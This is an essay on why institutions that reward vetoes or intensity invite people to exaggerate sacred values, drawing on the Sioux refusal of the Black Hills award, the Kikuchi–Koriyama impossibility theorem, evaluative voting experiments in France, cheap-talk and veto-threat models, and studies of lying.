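# Strategic exaggeration of sacred values when vetoes or intensity are rewarded

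## What sacred values are and how institutions reward them

A sacred value is one that its holder says nobody may trade for other goods, no matter how much they are offered. People have said this of human life, holy places, old-growth forests and the right to vote. Committees, courts and legislatures often give such values extra weight, on the reasonable ground that someone whom no payment could compensate has more to lose than others. But the extra weight also gives people a reason to describe their ordinary preferences as sacred. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have each studied parts of this problem, mostly separately.

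The dispute over the Black Hills of South Dakota involves a claim of this kind. In 1980 the Supreme Court affirmed, by 8 to 1, a ruling that the United States had taken the land from the Sioux illegally. The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus $88 million in interest, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. The tribes have never taken the money. They hold that the land was never for sale and that accepting payment would amount to selling it (PBS, 2011). Frank Star Comes Out, president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, says in ICT's *Black Hills still not for sale* that all the Sioux tribes have given Washington the same answer since 1980. The Interior Department has invested the award in trust, and its present value is not public. *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports speculation that the interest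 alone exceeds $1 billion, and Teaching American History puts the total above $2 billion. By June 2026 all nine tribal nations in South Dakota had voted to develop legislation that would return the federal land in the hills, according to *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* (Perez, 2026).

*The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways to interpret a negotiator's claim that something is "not for sale." The claim may reflect a real constraint, so that no offer will change the answer. It may be a tactic to get more, so that the refusal lasts only until the price is high enough. Or the issue may be pseudo-sacred, meaning that it has a real tie to a sacred value but the holder will trade it under some conditions. Tenbrunsel and colleagues suspected that the main condition is what happens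 if the talks fail. They expected people to stand on principle when they have a good alternative to a deal and to trade when they don't, and an experiment with business students supported this.

A pseudo-sacred issue and a bluff can look the same to the other negotiator because both end in a trade, but they differ in what the person believed. Tenbrunsel and colleagues point out that a negotiator with a poor alternative may concede because a failed negotiation would harm the sacred thing more than the concession does. In their student exercise, a lumber company had bought the right to log four groves on land that a tribe held sacred. If a tribal negotiator gives up one grove to save the other three, that trade doesn't show that the original claim was a lie.

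An absolute claim is a public statement that one's position on an issue is non-negotiable, whether or not that is true. The claim is sincere if the person believes it when making it, even if they are mistaken. It is tactical if the person knows they would accept a trade but makes the claim for its effect.

An absolute claim also has a scope. The Sioux refusal covers exchanging land for money. The Christian Science Monitor's *When $1 billion isn't enough* reported that the Sioux want the land or at least a say in how others protect it, which leaves much to bargain over.

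### Sacred values and strong preferences

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one to which a moral community attaches "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse even to compare it with ordinary goods. The definition concerns what a community declares. In a footnote, Tetlock and colleagues call this an expressed preference and say that people's actual choices may contradict it.

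They also don't treat the refusal to compare as an error of calculation, because on their account the comparison itself damages the thing compared. A parent who works out a price for a child has already failed at being a parent. People who hear of such a calculation judge the person harshly, feel anger and contempt, and support punishment. Tetlock and colleagues also predict that the outrage grows the longer a decision maker considers the trade, even if the decision maker refuses in the end. We should therefore expect someone who sincerely holds a sacred value to refuse quickly, flatly and angrily, but such a refusal is easy to imitate.

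Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, approached the same phenomenon from decision research. They call a value "protected" if it resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions ("do not destroy forests") rather than from weighing outcomes. If so, people who hold them should be insensitive to quantity, and regard destroying a small forest as no less bad than destroying a large one. They should care about their own part in the act, and refuse to buy shares in a logging company even when the purchase would change nothing. They should also think the rule morally binding, get angry at proposed trade-offs, and persuade themselves that no trade-off is necessary. Across five experiments, *Protected Values* links each of these traits to resistance to trade-offs.

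A sacred value is different from a strong preference. Suppose two people oppose clearing a forest, but one would accept it in exchange for a cure for malaria and the other would not accept it for anything. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe a protected value in economic terms as one for which the rate of substitution with other goods is infinite. The person who would accept the cure has a finite rate, though it may be enormous. Intensity is how much an outcome matters to a person, as distinct from which outcome they prefer, and it can be very high without the value being sacred.

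A person who literally gave life infinite weight could not cross a street to collect $1,000, in Baron and Leshner's example, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is even coherent. A rule against certain acts is easier to follow than an infinite weight on certain outcomes, which favours Baron and Spranca's account. People also seem to make exceptions to such rules. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that when some harm is unavoidable, people become willing to accept trades they would otherwise refuse. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, found that people often acquiesce when someone redescribes the trade as routine or tragic.

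Responses collected by Lim and Baron (unpublished manuscript, 1997) suggest that calling one's opposition absolute is more than a way of expressing strong feeling. They asked 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, students said whether they did not oppose it, opposed it unless the benefits were great enough, or opposed it under any circumstances. Absolute opposition accounted for 54.5% of all responses. Absolute opponents were angrier than conditional opponents (4.29 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale), while conditional opponents were no angrier than people who did not oppose the action. Lim and Baron also asked whether it would be worse if twice as many people did the same thing. Conditional opponents agreed 50% of the time and absolute opponents only 36%, although absolute opponents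 felt more strongly about the issues.

That last pattern is hard to explain if absolute opposition is just the top end of an ordinary scale. The effect is modest, though, since in more than a third of cases people with an absolute objection still thought quantity mattered.

The same questionnaire included a question about whether it was all right to exaggerate the strength of one's opposition in public discussion. Students said yes in 50% of cases where their objection was absolute and 43% where it was conditional. The difference was reversed for nine of the 20 actions, and Lim and Baron concluded that posturing is not the only source of absolute answers. For anyone designing an institution, this difference probably matters less than the fact that approval of exaggeration was common among people who had nothing to gain from it in the study.

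### Vetoes, exemptions and sums

Institutions can reward an absolute claim with a veto or an exemption from a general duty. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, a government in the European Economic Community could hold up a majority vote by declaring that very important national interests were at stake. United States draft law exempts people from combat if their religious training and belief lead them to oppose war in any form, but not if they object only to a particular war.

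A claim can also count for more when people's values are combined. Economists valuing a forest for a cost-benefit analysis may ask people how much they would pay to save it and then average the answers. Baron (1997) argued in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that measuring values in money or utility can make decisions about the environment, risk and health care more efficient, even though current measures have several biases.

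Baron and Leshner name two problems that follow once such a measure lets people express absolute values. One is domination. If $v_i$ is what person $i$ reports and there are $n$ people, the average is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

and a single infinite report makes it infinite, whatever the others say. Nobody needs infinity for this, either. With invented numbers: if 999 residents would each pay $20 for a road through the forest and one resident reports a loss of $1 million, the sum is $19,980 for the road and $1 million against it.

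The other problem is deadlock. Money spent on the forest cannot go to hospitals, and someone else may hold that no forest is worth a human life. When both sides have infinite value, the measure cannot compare them, so it cannot support any decision.

Vetoes produce both problems in a different form. One holder can stop a project that everyone else wants, and two holders with opposite demands can leave a group unable to act. Deadlock favors whoever prefers the status quo, so if a proposed road hasn't been built yet, its opponents win. Exemptions are milder because an exempt person doesn't decide for the rest. But someone else has to take on the duty, and the arrangement fails if too many people claim one.

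Survey researchers have encountered this for decades as "protest responses", where people refuse to put any dollar value on a natural resource. One remedy is to ask a yes-or-no question about whether the respondent would accept a stated amount. This keeps infinite values out of the average, but it treats the refusal as a defect of the questionnaire, which some philosophers would reject. Baron and Leshner quote Elizabeth Anderson's objection that cost-benefit analysis has no place for goods that people value as unique, irreplaceable and higher than others.

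### Why groups don't simply ignore intensity

A group could avoid all of this if it decided by simple majority vote, but then a majority with little at stake could impose large losses on a minority. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 would each gain $1 from a measure and the other 40 would each lose $100. The measure passes by 60 votes to 40, for a total gain of $60 and a total loss of $4,000. When people would lose a burial ground or have to act against their conscience, money may not be the right unit, and the case for some protection for the minority gets stronger.

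Intensity is private information. People know roughly how strongly they feel, but others have to rely on what they say and do. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. A majority vote between two options is incentive compatible, because voting for the option one likes less can never help, but it collects no information about intensity. A rule that grants a veto to anyone who makes an absolute claim is not incentive compatible. Suppose noise from a new road would do $100 of harm to a resident who would gladly accept $150 in compensation. If the rule provides no compensation, the resident loses $100 by being honest and can avoid that loss by falsely claiming that the valley is sacred.

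Words alone are cheap for everybody, so a group may look for acts that are not. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because people without the claimed trait would find it too expensive. Let $V_S$ be what a successful claim is worth to a sincere claimant, $V_T$ what it is worth to a tactical one, and $c$ the cost of making it. The sincere claimant goes ahead if $V_S - c \geq 0$. The tactical claimant stays away if $V_T - c < 0$. The cost therefore separates the two when

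$$V_T < c \leq V_S$$

that is, when it exceeds what the claim is worth to a tactical claimant and does not exceed what it is worth to a sincere one. If stopping the road is worth $100 to the resident who dislikes noise and $5,000 to a neighbour with a family grave in its path, any cost above $100 and up to $5,000 will do. At $80 both of them claim, and at $6,000 neither does.

Sometimes no single cost can meet the condition. If a rival developer would gain $1 million from delaying the road, any cost high enough to deter the developer might also deter the neighbour. Wealth causes a similar problem, since a poor family may be able to give up less for a grave than a rich one would spend on a view. The condition is easier to meet when the required act is harder for the pretender. Years of attendance at a ceremony, for example, are easier for a believer than for someone who finds the ceremony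 tedious. With separate costs $c_S$ for the believer and $c_T$ for the pretender, the requirement becomes $c_S \leq V_S$ and $c_T > V_T$, which a group can sometimes meet even when no single cost would work.

The Sioux have done at least two things that might count as costly signals. Some of the tribes bought parts of Pe'Sla, a meadow in the Black Hills that they use for ceremonies, in 2012, 2015 and 2018, according to the court complaint described in CBS News' *9 tribes sue to stop exploratory drilling in Black Hills*. They were paying for land in a region that, on their account, was already theirs, although the land's resale value makes the net cost less than the price. They have also refused the award. The money remains in trust, so they have so far given up only the use of it, which is a smaller loss than the headline figure suggests. But Teaching American History counts them among the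 poorest people in the country, so going more than four decades without that use is still a heavy sacrifice, and a claimant merely holding out for a better price would probably have settled long ago. It is harder to tell whether the issue is pseudo-sacred, because that would show only if refusing the money endangered the hills themselves.

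## Why rewarding intensity makes exaggeration pay

Suppose three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Carla, have to decide whether to put a floodlit sports pitch on land they share. Each of them scores the project from −10 to +10 according to how much they would gain or lose, and it goes ahead if the scores add up to more than zero. Ann and Ben would mildly enjoy the pitch, so their true scores are +2 each. Carla's bedroom faces the lights, so her true score is −9. If everyone is honest, the sum is −5 and the neighbours reject the project, which a majority vote would have approved. Rejecting it is the right decision if we care about the total.

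Now suppose Ann reports +10 instead of +2. The sum rises to +3 and the project goes ahead. Carla can't do much about this, because her honest score is already −9 and she can lower it by only one point. The neighbours adopted scoring to protect people with a lot to lose, but people with little at stake have the most room to exaggerate. If all three report the most extreme score allowed, the sum is 10 + 10 − 10 = +10. Scoring then gives the same result as a majority vote and no longer protects Carla.

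The neighbours might instead let anyone who would lose 8 or more veto a project. The next proposal is a shared workshop, worth +6 to Ann, +6 to Ben and −2 to Carla, who dislikes the noise a little. Carla reports −9 and vetoes it. She avoids a loss of 2, and the group forgoes a net gain of 10. Any other mild opponent would do the same, so anyone who objects at all can block a project, even though the veto was meant for people who face serious harm.

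Exaggeration helped a mild majority under the scores and a mild minority under the veto. The scores end up working as a simple majority vote and the veto as a unanimity rule, so the neighbours count only how many people are on each side and learn nothing about how much each person cares.

It is tempting to look for a cleverer formula, but with two options there is a short argument that most of them will fail. Let $v$ be what a project is worth to Carla, and let $P(r)$ be the probability, given what she expects the others to report, that it goes ahead if she reports $r$. Her expected payoff is

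$$v \cdot P(r)$$

If $v$ is negative, she wants $P(r)$ to be as small as possible, and the same report achieves this whether she would lose 2 or 9. So if one negative report lowers the probability more than another, every opponent will send it. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, state that when people's values are independent, a rule is incentive compatible only if the project's average probability of going ahead can depend on the sign of a person's report but not on its size. The veto violates this condition because a report of −2 lets the workshop go ahead and a report of −9 stops it.

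### The theorem of Kikuchi and Koriyama

The basic difficulty remains with three or more options, even though people can then also differ in how they feel about the middle ones. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that it holds for any number of options and any group of two or more people.

In Kikuchi and Koriyama's model, each person gets a payoff between 0 and 1 from each option, and only they know it. Nobody can pay anybody else. Everyone reports their payoffs, and a rule turns the reports into a choice, possibly by lottery. The model assumes that the payoffs have a joint probability density with full support, which means roughly that every combination of payoffs across the group is possible, but no single combination has a positive probability. This assumption is weak. It allows one person's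 payoffs to depend on another's, as they surely do when members of a congregation all object to the same road, and it allows some people to have systematically more at stake than others.

They want a rule that is both efficient in advance and incentive compatible. A rule is efficient in advance if, before people learn their own payoffs, no other rule would give someone a higher expected payoff without giving someone else a lower one. They prove that a rule has both properties if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person always gets their favourite option.

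The proof has two steps. In the first, they show that every efficient rule amounts to adding up scores. There must be weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, none negative and summing to one, such that the rule picks the option $x$ with the largest value of

$$\lambda_1 u_1^x + \lambda_2 u_2^x + \dots + \lambda_n u_n^x$$

where $u_i^x$ is person $i$'s payoff from option $x$. A dictatorship is the special case in which one person has all the weight.

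In any other case, at least two people have positive weight, so at least one of them has no more than half the total weight. The second step is to show that this person gains by exaggerating. Raising their favourite option's score to 1 can only move the outcome towards that option, and lowering their worst option's score to 0 can only move it away from that one. Reporting these extremes is therefore never worse for them than reporting the truth.

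Exaggerating is sometimes better than reporting honestly. Suppose Carla has a weight of 0.3, and gets 0.7 if a road stays unbuilt and 0.4 if it goes ahead. Her honest report contributes 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.09 against the road, whereas reporting 1 and 0 contributes 0.3. If the others favour the road by a weighted margin between 0.09 and 0.3, she can stop it only by exaggerating. Full support guarantees that such margins sometimes occur.

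The condition about half the weight matters because someone with more than that may have no need to exaggerate. If Carla's weight were 0.8, her honest report would contribute 0.24, and the others could contribute at most 0.2 against her. But each of the others would then hold less than half the weight and would be tempted to exaggerate.

The result is stronger when there are only two options and nobody has more than half the weight. Reporting the extremes is then at least as good as any other report, whatever others do, so people don't need to guess whether others are honest. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), an earlier paper by Kikuchi and Koriyama, applies this to groups such as states or parties that cast weighted votes together. A state whose citizens split 55 to 45 could divide its weight in that proportion, but each state does better by giving all its weight to the winner. When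 every state does this, they are all worse off in expectation than they could have been.

A statement that a road is unacceptable at any price works like Carla's exaggerated report, since it puts the road at the bottom of the scale and its absence at the top. The theorem gives a reason to expect such statements from people with moderate views, even if they aren't unusually dishonest. It doesn't cover how much a group loses by settling for an imperfect rule, which Kikuchi and Koriyama leave for later work.

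### Rules that ignore intensity

If people will exaggerate whatever intensity they report, a group may do better by not asking. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, show that this holds for choices between two options when people's values are private and independent of each other and no money changes hands. Among incentive-compatible rules, a weighted majority vote then has the highest expected total payoff. Each person's weight depends on how much they can expect to gain when their side wins. The weights are fixed beforehand, so voters can't raise their own by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

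Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study groups in which no member stands out in advance and neither option is more likely to be the popular one. If members' values are also independent of one another, majority voting is the best incentive-compatible rule that treats people alike.

These results leave some room for protecting minorities. Suppose that on any given project each neighbour has a two-thirds chance of gaining 2 and a one-third chance of losing 9, independently of the others. Under majority voting the expected total is about −0.44 per project, so the neighbours would be better off never building anything. If they require unanimity it is about +1.78, which is as good as perfect honesty could achieve. In general, the best threshold requires the share of supporters to exceed

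$$\frac{L}{G + L}$$

where $G$ is the average gain of a supporter and $L$ the average loss of an opponent. Here that is 9/11, or about 82%, which among three people means all of them. (There is no conflict with the impossibility theorem, since a world with only two possible values per person lacks full support.)

So a group can account for intensity by estimating it beforehand and setting the voting threshold to match. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can do this. Participants saw a project's possible gains and losses and proposed a threshold before learning their own stake. On average, they asked for larger majorities when opponents stood to lose more than supporters would gain, and their rules did better than simple majority voting. But fewer than half of the proposals were optimal, some protected the wrong side,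 and the proposed rules would have captured only 63% of the achievable surplus.

A threshold also treats all opponents alike, however much they would lose. Suppose instead that an opponent loses either 1 or 17, with equal probability. The average loss is still 9, so the neighbours should still require unanimity. If Ann and Ben gain 2 each and Carla would lose 17, they are right to stop, but if she would lose only 1, stopping gives up a total gain of 3. Asking Carla how much she would lose won't help. In large groups the waste can be severe. *Garbled Elections*, a 2006 paper by Schmitz and Tröger, found that in the worst case even the best majority threshold is hardly better than deciding at random whether to provide a public good.

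Ignoring intensity isn't always optimal. Schmitz and Tröger show that when people's values are correlated and members of a minority tend to feel more strongly, everyone may prefer, in advance, a rule that decides by coin toss unless one side has a large majority. Under that rule, people still don't report how strongly they feel.

Azrieli and colleagues found an exception in which reported intensity does help. In a three-member homeowners' association that must treat all ballots alike, two members nearly always stand to gain 10 or lose 100 from a project, and the third nearly always stands to gain or lose 1. The best rule that ignores intensity is unanimity, which gives an expected total gain of about 2.6. The association can raise this to about 5 by also approving a project when the reports are +10, +10 and −1. The low-stakes member has no incentive to lie because the full rule gives the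 project a 25% chance of approval whatever that member reports. To keep that chance constant, the rule has to approve the project after some bizarre combinations, such as three reports of −100.

This works because the size of a report indicates which kind of member sent it. Feeling more strongly on the day doesn't give a member more influence. The method also requires the association to know the exact odds of each value, and Azrieli and colleagues note that it becomes impossible if truth-telling has to be best regardless of what the others report. I would not expect a real association to manage it.

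### Infinite claims and capped scales

The neighbours' scale stopped at 10. Without a limit, Ann could answer Carla's −9 with +20, Carla could reply with −50, and neither would have a best report because a more extreme one is always available. This process leads to claims of infinite value, which beat every finite report and are as easy to state as "a great deal". They bring back the domination and deadlock that Baron and Leshner described.

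An obvious repair is to cap the scale. Let the limits be $-M$ and $+M$. If everyone exaggerates as far as they can, the sum is

$$M \times (\text{supporters} - \text{opponents})$$

and $M$ has no effect on whether this is positive. The cap prevents one person from dominating and makes the sum meaningful, but what it produces is a majority vote. Kikuchi and Koriyama's payoffs already lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem covers capped scales from the start.

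The cap does matter when only some people exaggerate. On a scale up to 100, Ann can turn a mild +2 into +100 and outvote eleven honest opponents who each report −9. A shorter scale reduces her advantage, but it also prevents people with strong feelings from showing how strong they are. If scores run only from −3 to +3, Carla can go no lower than −3, and the sports pitch goes ahead by +1 even though nobody exaggerates.

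In evaluative voting, voters grade each of several candidates, and the highest total wins. Approval voting is the simplest version, where the only grades are 0 and 1. *Preference Intensity Representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) shows that in large elections, two score-adding rules are strategically equivalent if their extreme ballots are the same after rescaling. A scale from 0 to 20 should therefore work just like approval voting if everyone votes strategically. *Overstating* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2010), a working paper, adds that voters need not overstate when the electorate is small. This is compatible with Kikuchi and Koriyama's proof, which concerns only a person's best and worst options. Someone on a small committee may still have good reason to give a middling candidate a middling grade.

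### How voters use scores in practice

French researchers have tested these predictions next to polling stations. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment during the first round of the 2012 presidential election, in which 2,340 volunteers filled in an approval ballot and a graded ballot for the same candidates. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports a similar experiment for the 2017 election, with 1,677 participants in Hérouville and Strasbourg.

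The grades voters give to candidates between their favourite and least favourite are more informative than the grades they give to those two, since an honest voter might also give the favourite the top grade and the least favourite the bottom one. A strategic voter should give the maximum to every candidate they want to help and the minimum to everyone else. Many participants did not do this. In Saint-Étienne in 2012, where the grades were 0, 1 and 2, about 53% of voters gave only a 1 to at least one candidate they had approved on the other ballot. In Strasbourg in 2017, only around 45% of the people who did not approve of Jean-Luc Mélenchon gave him a 0 on the same scale.

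Participants also reacted to labels that a strategic voter would ignore. Replacing the grades 0, 1 and 2 with −1, 0 and 1 doesn't change who wins if people fill in their ballots the same way. But in 2017, after adjusting for the shift, the average grade of Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, rose from 0.14 on the first scale to 0.37 on the second. Marine Le Pen's barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. People seem to have been reluctant to give a negative grade to a candidate they had no strong view about.

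Voters used the ends of the scale much more often for candidates who divided the public. The vast majority of people who did not approve of Le Pen or François Fillon gave them the lowest grade. These grades are the closest the French data come to sacred values, but they could be either sincere or strategic, because a voter who finds Le Pen intolerable and a voter who merely wants her to lose would both give her the minimum.

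I think this is decent evidence that many people don't automatically exaggerate when given a scale, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave in a committee or a planning dispute. The experimental ballots didn't elect anyone, and one ballot almost never changes the result of a national election anyway, so voters had very little to gain by exaggerating. Votes that depart from the best strategy also aren't always honest. In the experiment by Grüner and colleagues, voting for one's own interest was always both the best strategy and the sincere choice, yet participants did so only about 85% of the time.

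Exaggeration can distort the result of a scoring rule even when most people are honest. Baujard and colleagues point out that on a longer scale, people who use the whole range have more effect on the total than people who use it to express nuance. If a few members of a group exaggerate and the rest are candid, the result may be worse than if everyone exaggerated, because those few then decide the outcome.

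### What the argument assumes

The argument against rewarding intensity depends on several conditions, and institutions can change some of them.

The neighbours make only one decision. If Carla had to vote on many projects and could claim a severe loss only a few times, she would want to save her claims for the projects that hurt her most. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking enough independent decisions in this way can bring a group close to an efficient outcome.

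No money changes hands, and a claim costs nothing to make. A charge of 5 for using the veto would stop Carla from blocking the workshop but not from blocking the pitch, although differences in wealth would again be a problem.

A dislike of lying can also keep people from exaggerating. If Ann dislikes lying by an amount $c$, and an exaggeration has probability $p$ of changing the result, which would be worth $g$ to her, she exaggerates only when $p \cdot g > c$. In a national election $p$ is so small that even a slight dislike of lying is enough to keep her honest, which may explain part of the French results. Among three neighbours $p$ can be close to one, so the same slight dislike may not stop her.

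Finally, nobody in the model checks Carla's claims, and her payoff stays private whatever she says. Real neighbours could listen from her bedroom at night or measure the noise from the workshop, and refuse the veto if the evidence didn't support her claim. It is less obvious what they should measure if she says that the land is sacred.

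## What words alone can convey about a refusal

If the neighbours can't check whether the land is sacred to Carla, they have only her word for it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be verified. Cheap talk can still be informative. Two friends arranging to meet will believe each other about where they plan to be, because neither gains from lying. If their interests were completely opposed, each should ignore what the other said. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between and found that a speaker can reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

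Suppose the neighbours are going to build the floodlit pitch and must decide how much screening to put up for Carla. The harm the lights would do her is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only she knows the true one. The neighbours want the amount of screening, $a$, to match the harm. Carla wants slightly more than that, by an amount $b$. Their payoffs are

$$-(a - \theta)^2 \quad \text{for the neighbours}, \qquad -(a - \theta - b)^2 \quad \text{for Carla.}$$

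Let $b$ be 0.05. If the neighbours took Carla's figures at face value, she would report 0.45 when the harm was 0.40. They would learn to subtract 0.05, she would add more to make up for it, and soon her figures would mean nothing.

With a bias of 1/20, Carla can still credibly tell the neighbours which of three broad ranges the harm falls in: below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15. They then provide screening at the middle of that range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the harm is 0.40, she would like 0.45. Reporting the true range gets her 0.30. She can't exaggerate slightly, because the next range up would get her 0.73, which is further from what she wants.

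At each boundary, Carla must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, shows that the boundaries therefore satisfy

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

which makes each range wider than the one below it by $4b$. Here the widths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. A fourth range wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest had no width at all, the other three would need 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1.

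The same formula shows what happens to the strongest category as Carla's interests move away from her neighbours':

| Carla's bias | Most categories possible | Chance that she uses the strongest | Average harm when she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 53% | 0.73 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 70% | 0.65 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 90% | 0.55 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

In the last row the neighbours learn nothing, since 0.50 is what they would have guessed without asking her.

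These results don't determine which words go with which category. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) assume that people never treat a stronger word as a sign of weaker feeling. They show that once speakers and listeners discard any strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, a speaker with an upward bias uses only the strongest words. If Carla could choose from ten words ranging from "trivial" to "sacred", she would use only the top three, and "sacred" would cover every harm above 0.47.

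Carla has some reason for restraint because too much screening is bad for her too, but someone who only wants a road stopped has none. Wolitzky notes that words convey nothing if the speaker always prefers the same action out of two. This is why the neighbours learned nothing by asking about yes-or-no projects.

A speaker who isn't believed about how much things matter may still be credible about which matters more. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. Nobody would believe the seller that both are excellent. But the seller can credibly say which is better, because praising one means disparaging the other, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a lumber company might believe a tribe about which of four groves matters most, while doubting what it says about all four. But if the seller earned a higher commission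 on one good, the buyer should expect to hear that it was the better one, whether or not it was.

### Threats to refuse an offer

*Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) applied cheap talk to bargaining between a chooser and a proposer. The chooser speaks first. The proposer, who doesn't know the chooser's preferences, then makes a single proposal, which the chooser accepts or vetoes. After a veto, the status quo remains.

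In a hypothetical example, Congress wants to abolish a programme that costs $10 billion a year. The president's ideal budget for it is $1 billion, $3 billion, $7 billion or $12 billion, and Congress considers these equally likely. The president wants spending to be as close as possible to that ideal. A president whose ideal is $1 billion or $3 billion would sign a bill abolishing the programme, since zero is closer to either figure than $10 billion is. One whose ideal is $7 billion would veto any budget below $4 billion, and one whose ideal is $12 billion would veto any cut.

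If the president says nothing, Congress does best to propose abolition. Half the possible presidents would veto it, so expected spending is $5 billion, compared with $5.5 billion if Congress proposes a $4 billion budget.

If the president speaks first, the type who wants $1 billion promises to sign, because he prefers abolition to a $4 billion budget. The other three types threaten a veto. The type who wants $3 billion is bluffing, because he would have signed the original bill. Congress abolishes the programme after a promise and proposes $4 billion after a threat. The chance of a veto falls from a half to a quarter and expected spending falls to $4.5 billion, so Congress gains from listening even though it sometimes concedes.

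Matthews proved that speeches can never lead to more than two proposals, the proposer's favourite and one compromise, so a president who says "never" gets the same offer as one who says "probably not." Suppose instead that an ordinary threat got $4 billion and a stronger one got $6 billion. The $7 billion president, who only just accepts $4 billion, would make the stronger threat. Only the $3 billion president would then make the ordinary one, and Congress would stop offering $4 billion in response, knowing that he would sign anything.

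Vetoes still happen because the $12 billion president makes the same threat as the others and then rejects the compromise. Matthews calls it ironic that the more aggressive of the two proposals, which Congress prefers, is never vetoed. This is because Congress makes that proposal only to presidents who have said they will sign.

Threats don't always work, even in theory. If Congress ignores every speech, presidents have no reason to choose their words carefully, and Congress is then right to ignore them. Cameron and McCarty (2004) also point out that a threat can inform Congress only if some possible presidents prefer Congress's plan to the compromise. If the $1 billion president wanted $3 billion, all four possible presidents would make the threat, and Congress would learn nothing from it.

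### How "sacred" loses its meaning

The word "sacred" can lose its value in the same way. Suppose a share $s$ of residents sincerely hold a valley sacred and always say so, and a share $f$ of the others falsely say the same. The chance that a given claim is sincere is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1 - s)f}$$

If 10% of residents are sincere and 5% of the others make the same claim, about 69% of claims are sincere. If half of the others make it, the figure is 18%. If they all do, it is 10%, which is what a listener would have guessed before anyone spoke. Each false claimant lowers the figure only slightly. Sincere residents lose the most because they have no stronger word to switch to.

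Exaggeration makes sacred claims less informative more slowly when people share an interest in avoiding deadlock. A resident who would rather have the road as planned than a long delay or an expensive detour has no reason to call the valley sacred. Because residents like her don't make the claim, it still conveys some information when others do.

Repeated dealings can also discourage false claims. If Carla calls the valley sacred and then sells her part of it, her neighbours will discount her next claim, and she may decide that her credibility is worth more than the sale. But this works only if a false claim is eventually discovered. Repetition can also encourage false claims. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which a moderate president vetoes an early bill he would rather have signed, so that Congress will think he is an extremist and offer more next time. Congress may then make larger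 concessions early in his term to remove the temptation to bluff.

The third restraint is that many people dislike lying. Wolitzky describes a 2008 theoretical result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. It implies that in the screening example, if people use stronger words for stronger feelings, even a vanishingly small dislike of lying rules out all but the most informative pattern of speech. The dislike doesn't add any categories to that pattern, so at a bias of 1/4 or more the pattern still conveys nothing.

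### How much people dislike lying

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In the typical design, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular participant lied, but researchers can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

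Abeler and colleagues put the results on a scale where 0 means a group earned what an honest group would have earned, and 1 means everyone gave the most profitable report. The average was 0.234. If a die paid a dollar per spot, an honest group would average $3.50 and a group that always reported a six would average $6, so a score of 0.234 corresponds to about $4.09. Participants gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes made almost no difference, although the most anyone could gain was about $50.

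Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, participants reported their draws from an urn. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because claiming a win looks less suspicious when wins are common. In another, people lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. If the same holds for values, false claims should be most tempting in communities where many people sincerely hold the value, because another such claim would not seem unusual.

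A second meta-analysis, *The truth about lies* (2019), covers 565 experiments, including games in which one participant can mislead another. It calls the findings on when people are dishonest "to some extent unclear and even contradictory."

No one can expose an individual who lies about a private die roll or about their own values. Die-roll experiments are therefore good evidence that many people will pass up money to tell the truth even when they can't be caught. But people know what they rolled, whereas someone who says they would refuse any price for a valley may never have considered a serious offer. They can come to believe the claim while making it, and then a dislike of lying won't stop them from exaggerating.

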